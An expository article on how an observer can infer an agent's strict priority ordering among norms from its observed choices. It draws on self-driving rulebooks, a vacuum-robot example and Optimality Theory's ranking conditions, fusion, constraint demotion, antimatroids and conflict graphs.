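# How Observed Choices Determine a Priority Ordering Among Norms, and How Many Are Needed

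## Norms, conflicts between them and strict priority

A priority ordering among norms is a ranking that determines which norm an agent keeps when it cannot keep them all. People, organisations and machines act under several norms at once, and outsiders can rarely see how they rank them but can see what they choose. A driver who crosses a solid line to avoid a cyclist breaks one rule to keep another, which is evidence of how the driver ranks the two. The question is how much of an agent's ranking an observer who knows its norms can work out by watching its choices in a series of situations.

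### Norms and violations

A norm, or rule, is a requirement that a course of action can violate. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan describe norms as defining ideal rather than actual behaviour, so a norm remains in force even when an agent breaks it.

Some violations are yes-or-no, and others come in degrees. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) define a rule for a self-driving car as a function that gives every possible outcome a number, with zero for full compliance and higher numbers for worse violations. If the speed limit is 45 km/h, for example, a rule that measures the time spent above the limit gives a car that has to speed a reason to stop speeding soon, while a rule that scores any speeding as 1 does not. For collisions with people,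 they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid a collision will at least brake.

An observer has to know how a norm is measured as well as what it requires. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, a benchmark for self-driving software, tested two versions of the rule about staying on the correct side of the road. One version uses the whole outline of the car and the other uses only its centre point. Switching versions while keeping the ranking of the rules the same changed the preferred trajectory in 69 comparisons and changed which rule decided the comparison in 171. An observer who assumed the wrong version would often attribute the car's choice to the wrong rule.

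### A robot with four norms

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, simulated a vacuum-cleaning robot that looks after two rooms. A person wanders between the rooms and makes messes. The robot can recharge its battery at a dock, but it cannot repair damage. It has four norms:

- **Injury:** do not injure people or let them come to injury.
- **Damage:** do not suffer damage.
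- **Interruption:** do not talk to people while they are speaking.
- **Cleaning:** keep all the rooms clean.

Kasenberg and Scheutz gave each norm a numerical weight, and their robot adds up penalties. Drop the numbers, keep the order, and the robot has a priority ordering, meaning a ranking of all its norms from most to least important, without ties:

injury > damage > interruption > cleaning

We call this the true ordering. The observer does not know it and has to find it among the 24 ways of ranking four norms (4 × 3 × 2 × 1). The four norms form six pairs, and an ordering determines which norm in each pair ranks higher. Three of the pairs are adjacent in the true ordering, with no other norm ranked between the two: injury and damage, damage and interruption, and interruption and cleaning. In general, n norms have n! orderings, n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n − 1 adjacent pairs.

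For the purpose of finding a ranking, a conflict situation is a choice in which some norm favours one available option and another norm favours a different one. *Learning and obeying conflicting norms in stochastic domains* (Kasenberg, 2018) instead defines a norm conflict as any case in which an agent has zero probability of obeying all its norms together. That definition covers a case in which the robot has only the cleaning norm but cannot keep the rooms clean at every moment, because the person keeps making messes and the battery runs down. An observer learns nothing about priorities from this failure, because no other norm favours a different option.

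Kasenberg and Scheutz put their robot in three situations of this kind. In one, it finds a puddle that would damage it if it vacuumed, but that will evaporate in a few time steps. It waits, leaving the floor dirty in the meantime. In another, it finds broken glass, which would damage the robot and injure the person, and it cannot give a warning. It vacuums the glass and is damaged. In the third, it finds broken glass again but can warn the person, who may be on the phone. It interrupts the call and leaves the glass where it is.

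### One choice, step by step

Under strict priority, also called lexicographic priority, the choice between two options depends only on the highest-ranked norm on which they differ. The term "lexicographic" comes from dictionaries, which order words by their first letter and use the second only when the first letters match.

The phone call shows how this works. Suppose the person is talking when the robot arrives, and the robot has three options:

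| Option | Injury | Damage | Interruption | Cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the glass and say nothing | violated | kept | kept | violated |
| Vacuum the glass | kept | violated | kept | kept |
| Warn the person and leave the glass | kept | kept | violated | violated |

(The table simplifies a little. In the simulation the person changes rooms only now and then, so at any one moment the untouched glass is just a risk. Glass that lies there for good will almost surely injure somebody, and the table counts that as a violation.)

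The robot first checks its top norm, injury. Leaving the glass and saying nothing is the only option that violates it, so the robot rules that option out. It then checks damage, which vacuuming violates and warning does not, so it rules out vacuuming too. Only warning remains, so the robot warns the person. It never checks interruption or cleaning, although warning violates both.

A robot that counted broken norms would have vacuumed, since vacuuming breaks one norm and warning breaks two. Under strict priority, no amount of harm to lower norms outweighs a violation of a higher one, so the robot would interrupt ten calls and leave both rooms filthy for a week to avoid one scratch to itself. That is a severe way to decide, and whether a given agent decides that way is a separate question from how it ranks its norms. In these three situations, though, strict priority leads to the same choices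 as Kasenberg and Scheutz's weights.

The choice also tells us about the robot's ranking. If the robot had ranked the norm against interrupting above the norm against causing damage, and kept the rest of its ranking the same, it would have vacuumed the glass without interrupting anyone.

### Where the question arises

Engineers of self-driving cars already write down rankings of this kind. Censi and colleagues, who worked at the company nuTonomy, call their format a rulebook. It consists of a set of rules and a statement of which rules have priority over which. A rulebook may leave two rules tied or unranked, and developers can add the missing rankings later. A rulebook that ranks every rule without ties amounts to strict priority.

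In one of their examples, swapping two adjacent rules changes which trajectory a car takes. A car that meets an obstacle can stay blocked behind it, squeeze past it inside the lane, or leave the lane by a shorter or a longer detour. The top rule is not to stay blocked, and the bottom rule is to keep the path short. The two rules between them are to keep to the lane and to keep a clear distance from obstacles. The car squeezes past if the lane rule ranks above the distance rule, and leaves the lane if the order is reversed. It then takes the shorter detour because the two detours differ only on the path rule.

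A bystander who sees a car's manoeuvre has to infer the norms behind it. Chang and colleagues describe a Waymo car that swerved into the next lane when a scooter rider fell in front of it, giving up lane keeping to avoid a collision. They also describe a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to get round a large puddle, and they infer that the car put passenger comfort above staying on the correct side of the road. That inference depends on which norms the observer considers. A deep puddle can also make a car lose grip, so an observer who included a norm about grip might explain the same detour by safety.

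The number of possible rankings grows very fast with the number of rules. Chang and colleagues formalised 19 driving rules and put the number of possible orders at more than 10³⁵. That figure must include orders with tied or unranked rules, because 19 rules have only about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ orderings without ties. Chang and colleagues sorted the rules into groups, ranked the groups, and checked the result against people's preferences between pairs of trajectories. The ranking agreed with about 81 per cent of the preferences, slightly below a typical annotator's agreement with the crowd of about 84 per cent.

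When they let the order of the groups differ from one driving scenario to the next, agreement rose to about 86 per cent. Some of that gain may come from fitting each scenario's ordering to its own labels. But in one case, when several pedestrians walked up close to the car, most annotators wanted it to hold a predictable course, whereas the standard ranking made it swerve to keep its distance. An observer who looks for one ordering assumes that the agent uses it in every situation, and people's judgements about driving do not entirely support that assumption.

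Robots that learn from people face the observer's problem. Kasenberg points out that such a robot has to learn people's preferences between norms as well as the norms themselves, in case the norms conflict later. Some methods recover numerical weights instead of a ranking. Examples are Kasenberg and Scheutz's *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* and Deane and Ray's *Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which uses simulated traffic. Neufeld and colleagues instead take the ranking as given and compute the punishments that will train an agent to follow it. A request to a language model can also bring helpfulness into conflict with honesty or with avoiding harm, and researchers have published rankings of values inferred from models' answers.

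### Grammars as rankings

Linguists have worked on the same mathematical problem since the 1990s. In *Optimality Theory* (1993), Prince and Smolensky proposed that all languages share one set of constraints on linguistic forms. The constraints conflict, and speakers often violate them. A grammar is a strict ranking of the constraints, and languages differ mainly in how they rank them.

*Optimality* (Prince and Smolensky, 1997) gives short examples of conflicting constraints. One constraint requires every sentence to have a subject, and another requires every word to contribute to the meaning. The two conflict in sentences about the weather. English ranks the subject constraint higher, so its speakers say "it rains", with an "it" that means nothing. Italian has the opposite ranking, so its speakers just say "piove". A made-up word, *batak*, can also show such a conflict. Suppose one constraint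 forbids syllables that end in a consonant, and another requires speakers to pronounce every sound in the word. Speakers who rank the syllable constraint higher say *bata*, and speakers with the opposite ranking say *batak*. Someone who knows the two constraints and hears one of these pronunciations can tell how the speaker ranks them.

Put "norm" for "constraint" and this is the observer's problem with the robot:

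| Norms | Optimality Theory |
|---|---|
| norm | constraint |
| situation | input, such as a word to pronounce |
| available option | candidate form |
| priority ordering | grammar |
| observed choice | the form that speakers use |

The decision procedure is also the same. In Prince and Smolensky's recursive definition, it compares two candidates on the top constraint and, if they tie, discards that constraint and starts again with the rest. The definition doesn't depend on the constraints being about language, so a proof about learning constraint rankings also holds for norms under strict priority. Tesar and Smolensky, in *Learnability in Optimality Theory (short version)*, show that a learner can deduce a ranking efficiently from examples, despite the huge number of possible grammars.

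Optimality Theory assumes that the learner already knows the constraints and the competing candidates, because every language shares them. This is a drawback when the theory is borrowed to study robots, since the observer has no universal list of norms or of the options the robot passed over. Language learners also lack some information. They cannot hear how a speaker groups sounds into syllables or words into phrases, and some constraints apply to those groupings. An observer who cannot tell whether the robot suffered any damage has a similar problem.

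### Knowing the ordering and predicting the choices

The observer may want to identify the robot's ordering, which means getting all six pairs right, or may only want to predict what the robot will do next. It is possible to predict well without knowing the whole ordering. Suppose the observer has seen only the robot's choices about the puddle, the glass and the phone call. None of the three shows how the robot ranks interruption against cleaning, since the warning violated both norms at once. An observer who has that pair the wrong way round could still predict nearly everything the robot does in a home where the two norms rarely conflict, but would make a wrong prediction every day in a home where they conflict daily.

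An observer may not know which norm in that pair ranks higher, either from having seen too few choices or because none of the robot's possible choices would reveal the ranking. Suppose the robot can ask people to lift their feet so that it can vacuum under the desk. If somebody is on the phone, asking breaks the interruption norm and keeping quiet leaves the floor dirty. Seeing the robot choose once in this situation would settle the ranking. Now suppose the robot can speak only to warn people of hazards. Talking then never gets a floor cleaner, so no choice sets the two norms against each other, and the observer could watch for years without learning which ranks higher.

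## Turning observed choices into limits on the ordering

A single choice seldom reveals a whole ordering. When the robot interrupts a phone call to warn somebody about broken glass, its choice rules out only some of the 24 possible orderings. To learn from many choices, an observer has to write down exactly which orderings each one rules out, then find the orderings that remain.

### From a choice to a ranking condition

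The observer first lists the options that the robot had and the norms that each option violates. The observer then compares the chosen option with every rejected option in turn. In each comparison, every norm gets one of three marks:

- W ("winner") if the norm favours the chosen option, because that option violates it less
- L ("loser") if the norm favours the rejected option
- e ("equal") if both options violate the norm to the same degree

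In the phone call, the robot warned the person and rejected two other options, which makes two comparisons:

| Warning the person, compared with | Injury | Damage | Interruption | Cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the glass and saying nothing | W | e | L | e |
| Vacuuming the glass | e | W | L | L |

The robot chose the warning, so under strict priority the norm that decides each comparison must be marked W. At least one norm marked W must therefore outrank every norm marked L. Prince, in *Entailed Ranking Arguments* (2002), named this requirement an elementary ranking condition, or ranking condition for short, and worked out the logic of such conditions. Choosing the warning over silence requires injury to outrank interruption, and choosing it over vacuuming requires damage to outrank both interruption and cleaning. Five of the 24 orderings satisfy both conditions.

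A comparison with several Ws gives a looser condition. When the robot found broken glass and could not warn anyone, it vacuumed the glass and was damaged. Leaving the glass would have violated both the injury norm and the cleaning norm, so both get a W, and the damage norm gets an L. This requires only that injury or cleaning outrank damage. The observer cannot tell from this choice alone whether the robot acted to prevent injury or to clean.

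Prince (2017), in *Representing OT Grammars*, points out that choices often establish "X or Y outranks Z", but no choice can establish "X outranks Y or Z". This is because a norm marked L would have decided for the rejected option if it had come first, so every norm with an L must rank below some norm with a W.

The marks also determine how many orderings a comparison rules out. If A norms carry a W and B norms carry an L, the comparison leaves a share A/(A + B) of all orderings (Riggle 2010, *Sampling Rankings*). This is because the highest of those A + B norms must carry a W, and each of the A + B norms is the highest in an equal share of all orderings. "Damage outranks interruption and cleaning" therefore leaves a third of the orderings, or 8 of 24, while "injury or cleaning outranks damage" leaves two thirds, or 16. The observer learns most when only one norm favours the chosen option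 and many oppose it.

A single choice among many options can determine the whole ordering. Riggle's *The Complexity of Ranking Hypotheses in Optimality Theory* (2008) works through a choice among six options under three constraints, C1, C2 and C3. Four of the five comparisons yield "C1 outranks C2", "C3 outranks C2" (twice) and "C2 or C3 outranks C1". The fifth has no L, so it sets no limit. Since C1 outranks C2, C3 must outrank C1, which leaves only the ordering C3 > C1 > C2.

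The comparison with no L contributed nothing to that result. Suppose the robot could have warned the person, left the glass, and scratched itself on the door frame. Compared with this option, the plain warning gets a W for damage and an e for everything else. The plain warning wins under all 24 orderings, so the robot's choice of it is no evidence about the order. A comparison in which every mark is an e also gives no evidence.

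If the robot had chosen to scratch itself for no benefit, damage would carry an L and no norm would carry a W. No ordering of these four norms can explain such a choice. Either the observer has made a mistake, or the robot has a norm that the observer doesn't know about, or the robot doesn't follow strict priority.

### Mistakes about the menu and the violations

An observer who overlooks an option the robot had misses a condition on the ordering. The search then ends with more orderings than necessary, but the true one is still among them. Listing an option the robot did not have is worse, because it can rule out the true ordering. For example, a robot that ranks interruption above damage might find the glass while its brush is jammed. It cannot vacuum, so it interrupts the call to prevent an injury. An observer who doesn't know about the brush will wrongly conclude that the robot interrupted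 the call to avoid damage, and that damage outranks interruption.

Linguists run a similar risk because they usually write their lists of candidate forms by hand. Riggle warns that results from an incomplete list depend on the analyst having considered all the relevant candidates.

Some mistakes about violations also do more harm than others. Riggle sets out a rule from Prince's logic under which the three marks form a scale from L through e to W. Moving a norm's mark towards W weakens the condition, and moving it towards L strengthens it. Suppose the caller had hung up just before the robot spoke. Interruption should then get an e, and the comparison with vacuuming shows only that damage outranks cleaning. An observer who thinks the call was still going on gives interruption an L and adds "damage outranks interruption" without any evidence for it. An observer who is unsure between two marks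 should therefore choose the one nearer to W, which loses some information but does not rule out the true ordering.

How finely the observer measures a norm also matters. In *Implication & Impossibility in Grammatical Systems*, Prince (2006) describes six options and three constraints that count violations, where a different option wins under each of the six possible rankings. If one constraint can register at most one violation, two of the six options can no longer win under any ranking.

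The same thing can happen with the robot. Suppose it interrupts a caller once and leaves two rooms dirty, when it could have interrupted twice and left only one room dirty. If the observer counts interruptions, interruption gets a W and cleaning an L, so the robot evidently ranks interruption higher. If the observer records only whether the robot interrupted at all, the W becomes an e, and no ordering can explain the choice, even though it is consistent.

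### Combining conditions by fusion

Two conditions can imply something that neither implies alone. The robot waited for a puddle to evaporate instead of vacuuming it, so damage outranks cleaning. It also vacuumed the broken glass, so injury or cleaning outranks damage. Since cleaning ranks below damage, injury must outrank damage.

Prince's operation of fusion turns this kind of reasoning into a calculation. The observer writes the conditions in rows, one column per norm, and adds a new row by these rules:

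- if a norm has an L in any row, it gets an L
- if it has an e in every row, it gets an e
- otherwise it gets a W

| | Injury | Damage | Interruption | Cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the puddle to dry | e | W | e | L |
| Vacuuming the glass | W | L | e | W |
| Fusion | W | L | e | L |

The new row is a ranking condition like any other: injury outranks damage and cleaning.

Fusion is valid because the robot's true ordering must satisfy the fused condition. Among the norms that have a W or an L in some row, the one ranked highest in that ordering cannot have an L anywhere, because a norm with a W in the same row would then have to rank above it. It therefore has only Ws and es, so fusion marks it W. It also outranks every norm that fusion marks L, as the fused condition requires.

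Riggle gives an example in which three conditions put one constraint above all the others, although no single condition does so. With the robot's norms in place of his constraints, it looks like this:

| Condition | Injury | Damage | Interruption | Cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury or damage outranks interruption | W | W | L | e |
| Injury or cleaning outranks damage | W | L | e | W |
| Damage or interruption outranks cleaning | e | W | W | L |
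| Fusion | W | L | L | L |

The three conditions rule out interruption, damage and cleaning, respectively, as the top norm. Only injury remains, so it outranks the other three. The condition that rules out cleaning is necessary for this conclusion even though it doesn't mention injury, because without it cleaning could rank first.

The observer should keep the original conditions after fusing them. "Injury outranks everything else" by itself allows six orderings, but the three conditions together allow only four, because at least one of damage and interruption must also outrank cleaning.

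Fusion can also expose a contradiction. Take three norms a, b and c, and suppose that the choices require "a or c outranks b", "b or c outranks a" and "a or b outranks c". Any two of these conditions can hold together, but all three cannot, because together they bar every norm from the top place. Their fusion has an L in every column. Prince proved that a set of conditions is inconsistent exactly when some group of them fuses to a row with at least one L and no W.

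He also proved that every condition that follows from a set of conditions follows from the fusion of some group of them. But the observer may not know which group to fuse, and 30 conditions form more than a billion groups. That is too many to test, but there is a much quicker way.

### Recursive constraint demotion

The quicker way is an algorithm called recursive constraint demotion, which Bruce Tesar and Paul Smolensky devised in the early 1990s. Tesar and Smolensky (1998), in *Learnability in optimality theory*, present it as part of a general approach to learning grammars. It builds an ordering from the top down:

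1. Find every unplaced norm that has no L in any remaining condition, and place these norms together on the next level.
2. Delete every condition in which one of the norms just placed has a W, since that norm now outranks everything marked L there.
3. Repeat with the remaining norms and conditions until every norm has a place. If norms remain and all of them have an L, stop and report that no ordering fits.

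The robot's three choices give four conditions:

| Choice | Injury | Damage | Interruption | Cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the puddle to dry, don't vacuum it | e | W | e | L |
| Vacuum the glass, don't leave it | W | L | e | W |
| Warn the caller, don't stay silent | W | e | L | e |
| Warn the caller, don't vacuum the glass | e | W | L | L |

Only injury has no L, so it takes the top level. This satisfies the conditions from vacuuming the glass and from not staying silent, so the observer deletes their rows. Damage has no L in the two remaining rows, so it goes next, and the observer deletes those rows too. Interruption and cleaning share the bottom level because no condition separates them.

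Injury therefore ranks above damage, and damage ranks above both interruption and cleaning, which can go in either order. The three choices have reduced the 24 possible orderings to two and settled five of the six pairs.

*Easy and Hard Constraint Ranking in Optimality Theory* (Eisner, 2000) gives short proofs that the method works. Any ordering it produces fits the data, because the algorithm deletes a condition only after placing a norm that satisfies it. The algorithm also finds an ordering whenever one fits. The top norm of a fitting ordering cannot have an L, so there is always at least one norm to place. After a norm is placed, the remaining conditions do not involve it, so the fitting ordering still satisfies them with that norm removed.

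Eisner also shows that the algorithm generalises topological sorting, a standard way to schedule tasks that must wait for other tasks. In ordinary scheduling, a task waits for all its predecessors, whereas here a norm waits, in each condition where it has an L, for any one of the norms with a W.

The comparison led Eisner to a faster version. Tesar and Smolensky's procedure takes time proportional to the number of Ws and Ls multiplied by the number of norms. For each norm, Eisner's version counts the unsatisfied conditions in which that norm has an L. When the algorithm satisfies a condition, it lowers the counts of the norms marked L there, and a norm whose count reaches zero is ready to place. The algorithm therefore handles each W or L only once. With 20 norms and 1,000 comparisons, that means at most about 20,000 steps instead of up to 400,000. Working out which options violate which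 norms will usually take longer than finding the ordering.

The speed depends on having a list of comparisons. Some menus are too long to list, because a plan with just 20 yes-or-no decisions gives a robot more than a million options. Eisner proves that when the options are given only by a compact description like this, even checking whether a given ordering explains the choices is coNP-complete, so no algorithm can do it in a reasonable time in every case unless P = NP. An observer can still compare the robot's plan with a selection of alternatives. The resulting conditions are sound, but they may not exclude every ordering that a full comparison would.

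### What the levels leave out

For the robot's three choices, the levels from demotion describe the compatible orderings exactly. In general they don't, because the algorithm places every norm as high as it can go, whether or not the data require it to be there. Brasoveanu and Prince (2010), in *Ranking and necessity*, show how much this can hide. Suppose demotion puts norms a and b on the top level and c below them. At least four different states of the evidence could lie behind that result:

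| What the choices require | Compatible orderings |
|---|---|
| a and b both outrank c | 2 |
| a or b outranks c | 4 |
| a outranks c, and b can go anywhere | 3 |
| b outranks c, and a can go anywhere | 3 |

Suppose a later choice shows that c outranks b. If the earlier choices required b to outrank c, no ordering fits all the choices. If they required only that a or b outrank c, the ordering must be a > c > b. An observer who had kept only the levels, not the conditions, could not tell these two cases apart.

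Boersma (2008), in *Some Correct Error-driven Versions of the Constraint Demotion Algorithm*, notes that demotion overlooks orderings such as a > c > b, but he considers this unimportant because a language learner needs only one ordering that produces the right forms. An observer who wants to know how the robot ranks its norms needs every ordering that fits its choices. Yanovich (2011), in *On sets of OT rankings*, shows that any method that reports a single set of levels, including demotion, will sometimes claim more than the data support.

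The remedy is to store the conditions and rerun demotion after each new observed choice. The list need not grow indefinitely, because many conditions follow from others. Brasoveanu and Prince give an algorithm that finds the shortest equivalent list. For example, the robot's four conditions reduce to two: injury outranks damage, and damage outranks both interruption and cleaning.

### Testing whether a pair is determined

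A pair of norms is determined if the two norms stand in the same order in every compatible ordering. Demotion can check this without listing all the orderings, which would be slow. To find out whether the choices establish that injury outranks damage, the observer adds the condition that damage outranks injury and runs demotion on the enlarged set. If the set is inconsistent, every compatible ordering has injury above damage, so the pair is determined. Otherwise, demotion finds a compatible ordering with damage above injury, which shows that the choices do not establish the opposite order.

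The test takes one step on the robot's four conditions. None of them alone amounts to "injury outranks damage", but together they imply it. Injury was the only norm without an L, and the added condition, that damage outranks injury, gives it one. Every norm now has an L, so the algorithm stops without placing any of them, which means injury must outrank damage.

Swapping the Ws and Ls in any ranking condition likewise produces a condition that holds in exactly those orderings where the original fails. An observer can therefore test whether the evidence already implies the robot's choice in a comparison it has not yet faced.

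To check every pair of norms, the observer can run demotion once to get an ordering compatible with the observed choices, then test whether each pair could also be ranked the other way. For twenty norms this takes 190 tests, which a computer finishes almost instantly.

A list of determined pairs can still leave out much of what the observer knows. Suppose the observer has seen only two choices, different from those above. The robot leaves the floor dirty around a frayed live cable, because vacuuming there would damage the robot and give the person a shock. It also speaks up during a phone call, because the caller's chair is about to roll over it. The conditions are:

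- injury or damage outranks cleaning
- damage outranks interruption

If damage is the top norm, both conditions hold and the other three norms can come in any order, which gives six orderings. If injury is the top norm, the cable condition holds, but damage must still outrank interruption, which gives three more. Neither cleaning nor interruption can be the top norm. So 9 of the 24 orderings fit the two choices.

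The two choices show that damage outranks interruption, but they don't determine the order of the other five pairs. Injury does not have to outrank cleaning, because damage > cleaning > interruption > injury fits both choices. Damage does not have to outrank cleaning either, because injury > cleaning > damage > interruption also fits.

An observer who recorded only the determined pair would allow 12 orderings. The three extra orderings all rank cleaning first, so under them the robot would vacuum around the live cable, which the observer saw it refuse to do.

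A list of determined pairs can leave out even more information. Yanovich gives an example with five constraints and three conditions: C1 or C2 must outrank C5, C1 or C3 must outrank C5, and C3 or C4 must outrank C5. Together, these conditions eliminate 60 of the 120 orderings but don't determine the order of any of the ten pairs, so the list would be empty.

### Which sets of orderings can remain

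The simplest case of this kind has three norms and one condition, that at least one of a and b outranks c. Four orderings satisfy it, with the top norm written first: abc, bac, acb and bca.

No partial order describes this set. A partial order is a list of pairs, such as "a above b", that may leave other pairs open, and it admits every full ordering that respects the list. The orderings acb and bca are reverses, so they disagree on every pair. A partial order that admits both must therefore have an empty list, and would then admit all six orderings, including cab and cba. Berendsohn (2025), who uses this example in work on sorting with partial prior knowledge of the order, concludes that describing the four orderings requires a more general structure called an antimatroid.

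Demotion illustrates the idea of an antimatroid. Suppose we place the norms one at a time from the top. An unplaced norm can go next if, in every condition where it has an L, we have already placed a norm with a W there. In the example, a and b can go first, and c can go once we have placed either of them. Once a norm can go next, placing other norms never changes that. Whether it can go next depends only on which norms we have already placed, not on the order in which we placed them.

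Merchant and Riggle (2012), in *Erc Sets and Antimatroids*, prove that this structure fits ranking conditions exactly. They look at the groups of norms that could fill the top places. In the live-cable example, injury and cleaning could fill the top two places, but interruption and cleaning could not, because damage has to come before interruption. Such groups have two properties:

- Starting from any group, one can add a suitable norm, or take one away, and get another such group. The full set has nothing to add, and the empty group has nothing to take away.
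- Putting two such groups together gives another such group.

The second property follows from the conditions. If a group contains a norm marked L in a condition, it must also contain a norm marked W in that condition. If two groups satisfy this rule, so does their combination.

A collection of groups with both properties is an antimatroid. Merchant and Riggle show that every consistent set of ranking conditions produces an antimatroid, and that every antimatroid comes from such a set. Results about antimatroids, which mathematicians have studied since the 1940s, therefore apply to the observer's problem.

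As a result, observed choices cannot narrow the possible orderings to just any set. For example, no collection of the robot's choices can leave exactly abc and its reverse, cba. If both remain, a and c could each come first, so by the second property they could together fill the top two places. The orderings acb and cab must then be compatible with the choices as well, and the observer can rule them out only by also ruling out abc or cba.

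The same property explains why "a outranks b or c" never follows from observed choices. Under that statement, either b or c could rank first, but they could not take the top two places.

### Counting the compatible orderings

The number of compatible orderings measures how much uncertainty the observer has left. It falls whenever a choice rules out an ordering, even if the list of determined pairs doesn't change. The robot's two choices about the cable and the chair reduce it from 24 to 9. Riggle uses such counts to predict choices, picking the option that is best under the largest share of compatible orderings.

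Checking the orderings one by one is practical for four norms but not for 20, which have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings. Riggle's method works recursively. For each norm that could come first, it deletes the conditions that norm satisfies and counts the ways to arrange the remaining norms. The calculation often reaches the same set of remaining norms more than once, so storing and reusing the answer for each set saves work. This technique is called dynamic programming.

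It is convenient to organise the calculation by the group of norms in the top places. Start with the empty group, which counts as one way. For any larger group, consider each norm that could have been placed last, and add up the counts for the groups without that norm. For the cable and the chair, the results are:

| Norms in the top places | Possible orders among them |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Injury | 1 |
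| Damage | 1 |
| Injury, damage | 2 |
| Injury, cleaning | 1 |
| Damage, interruption | 1 |
| Damage, cleaning | 1 |
| Injury, damage, interruption | 3 |
| Injury, damage, cleaning | 4 |
| Damage, interruption, cleaning | 2 |
| All four | 9 |

Five of the 16 possible groups don't appear, because no compatible ordering begins with them. The 4 for injury, damage and cleaning is 2 + 1 + 1. If cleaning comes last of the three, the other two can precede it in two orders. If damage or injury comes last, the other two can precede it in only one order. The final 9 is 4 + 3 + 2, the counts for orderings that end with interruption, cleaning and injury respectively.

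The calculation needs only one number per group because whether a norm can go next depends on which norms are above it, not on their order. With 20 norms there are about a million groups and roughly ten million additions, which a laptop can handle easily. The 19 driving rules that Chang and colleagues formalised would need about half a million groups.

From the table, the observer can find that interruption ranks last in four of the nine orderings, cleaning in three and injury in two. To find how many rank injury above cleaning, the observer adds that condition and counts again, which gives six. The probability that injury ranks above cleaning is therefore two-thirds only if all nine orderings were equally likely to begin with. They may not have been, because an observer may have good reason to think that a household robot ranks injury above cleaning regardless of its past choices.

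Each additional norm doubles the number of possible groups, so the table eventually becomes too large. Riggle reports that deleting redundant conditions and storing partial results seem to keep his recursive count manageable for up to about 40 constraints.

No method is likely to count the compatible orderings quickly in every case. Graham Brightwell and Peter Winkler proved in 1991 that counting the full orderings that respect a partial order is #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems of counting solutions that are individually easy to check. Every partial order can be written as a set of ranking conditions with one W and one L each, so counting the orderings compatible with observed choices is at least as hard. Demotion and the test for determined pairs remain fast because they only require checking whether a compatible ordering exists.

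When an exact count is impractical, an estimate may be enough. Riggle suggests drawing orderings at random from those that fit the choices so far, and using the sample to estimate how many favour each option. The sample has to be drawn only from these compatible orderings. If 20 norms have a thousand compatible orderings left, an observer who drew from all possible orderings would need about 2.4 quadrillion draws, on average, to find a compatible one.

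## Finding priorities that no observation can settle

The number of compatible orderings falls as the observer sees more choices, but it may never fall to one. The robot's choices about the puddle, the glass and the phone call leave two orderings, which differ only in whether interruption or cleaning comes last. If the robot only ever faces these three situations, the observer can't find out which of the two orderings it follows.

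Orderings are equivalent if they produce the same choices in every situation under consideration. An observer of those situations can learn at most which class of equivalent orderings contains the agent's own. *The Mother of All Tableaux* (Merchant and Prince, 2016) defines a grammar in this way, as the set of all rankings that select the same forms. Prince points out that a single ranking often contains order relations that a linguist could reverse without changing the language.

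### Swapping two adjacent norms

If two adjacent norms are never on opposite sides of a comparison, swapping them changes no choice. To prove this, take an ordering with norm a directly above norm b, and compare the option the agent chooses with any option it rejects. There are three cases:

- A norm above both a and b distinguishes the options. The highest such norm decides, and the swap doesn't move it.
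- No higher norm distinguishes the options, but a or b does. If only one of them does, it decides in either order. If both do, they favour the same option, so it makes no difference which comes first.
- Neither a, b nor any higher norm distinguishes the options. Then a lower norm decides, and the swap doesn't move the lower norms.

The chosen option therefore still beats every rejected one after the swap.

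Interruption and cleaning meet this condition in the robot's three situations. Vacuuming the glass keeps both norms, and warning the caller breaks both. In every other comparison, at most one of the two norms distinguishes the options. Since the norms are also adjacent in the true ordering, the observer cannot find out which ranks higher.

The proof applies only to adjacent norms. Swapping two norms that are further apart also moves them past the norms in between, which can change a choice.

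### Pairs that a third norm settles

Injury and cleaning never conflict in the three situations either. Leaving the glass breaks both norms, and vacuuming it keeps both. The observer can still work out their order, because damage conflicts with each of them. The choices about the puddle and the glass show that injury ranks above damage and damage above cleaning, so injury must rank above cleaning.

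This inference depends on where the robot ranks damage. A robot that ranked damage above both injury and cleaning would leave the glass where it was and wait for the puddle to dry, so its choices would not determine how it ranked injury against cleaning.

When every conflict involves just two norms, the observations determine the order of a pair that never conflicts exactly when a chain of conflicts leads down from one norm to the other. A chain is enough to fix the order, and it is also necessary. Suppose no chain leads down from a to b, and add the requirement that b outranks a. This could cause a contradiction only by completing a loop, which would need a chain from a down to b. So some ordering puts b above a and still fits every observation. Ertemel (2026), in *Directional Revision under Two-Horizon Deliberation*, a study of how deliberation changes people's choices, gives this argument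 for partial orders in general and traces the result to Ben Dushnik and E. W. Miller in 1941.

Two norms that are adjacent in the priority ordering have no third norm between them, so their order cannot be inferred from a chain of other comparisons. If they also never conflict, no evidence about other norms will determine which has priority.

### The conflict graph

A conflict graph shows which pairs of norms can conflict on their own. Each norm is a point, and a line joins two norms if the agent can face a choice between two options that differ only on those norms, with each norm favouring a different option.

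Suppose for now that the agent faces only conflicts of this kind. An ordering then gives each line a direction, from the higher norm to the lower, and that direction determines what the agent chooses when the two norms conflict. Two orderings are therefore equivalent, meaning they always produce the same choices, exactly when they direct every line the same way.

The directions cannot form a loop, because no ordering puts a above b, b above c and c above a. Conversely, any set of directions without a loop comes from at least one ordering. We can build one by placing the norms from highest to lowest, each time choosing a norm that has no unplaced norm above it. Mathematicians call a loop-free set of directions an acyclic orientation, so the number of classes an observer can distinguish is the number of acyclic orientations of the conflict graph.

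Stanley (1973), in *Acyclic orientations of graphs*, found a formula for this number. It uses the chromatic polynomial, which gives the number of ways to colour the points with k colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Setting k to −1 and ignoring any minus sign in the result gives the number of acyclic orientations. For four norms, the formula gives:

| Pairs that can conflict | Colourings with k colours | Distinguishable classes |
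|---|---|---|
| All six | k(k − 1)(k − 2)(k − 3) | 24 |
| All but one | k(k − 1)(k − 2)² | 18 |
| Four, forming a ring | (k − 1)⁴ + (k − 1) | 14 |
| Three, forming a path | k(k − 1)³ | 8 |
| None | k⁴ | 1 |

Three lines in a path cannot form a loop, so each line can point either way, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possibilities.

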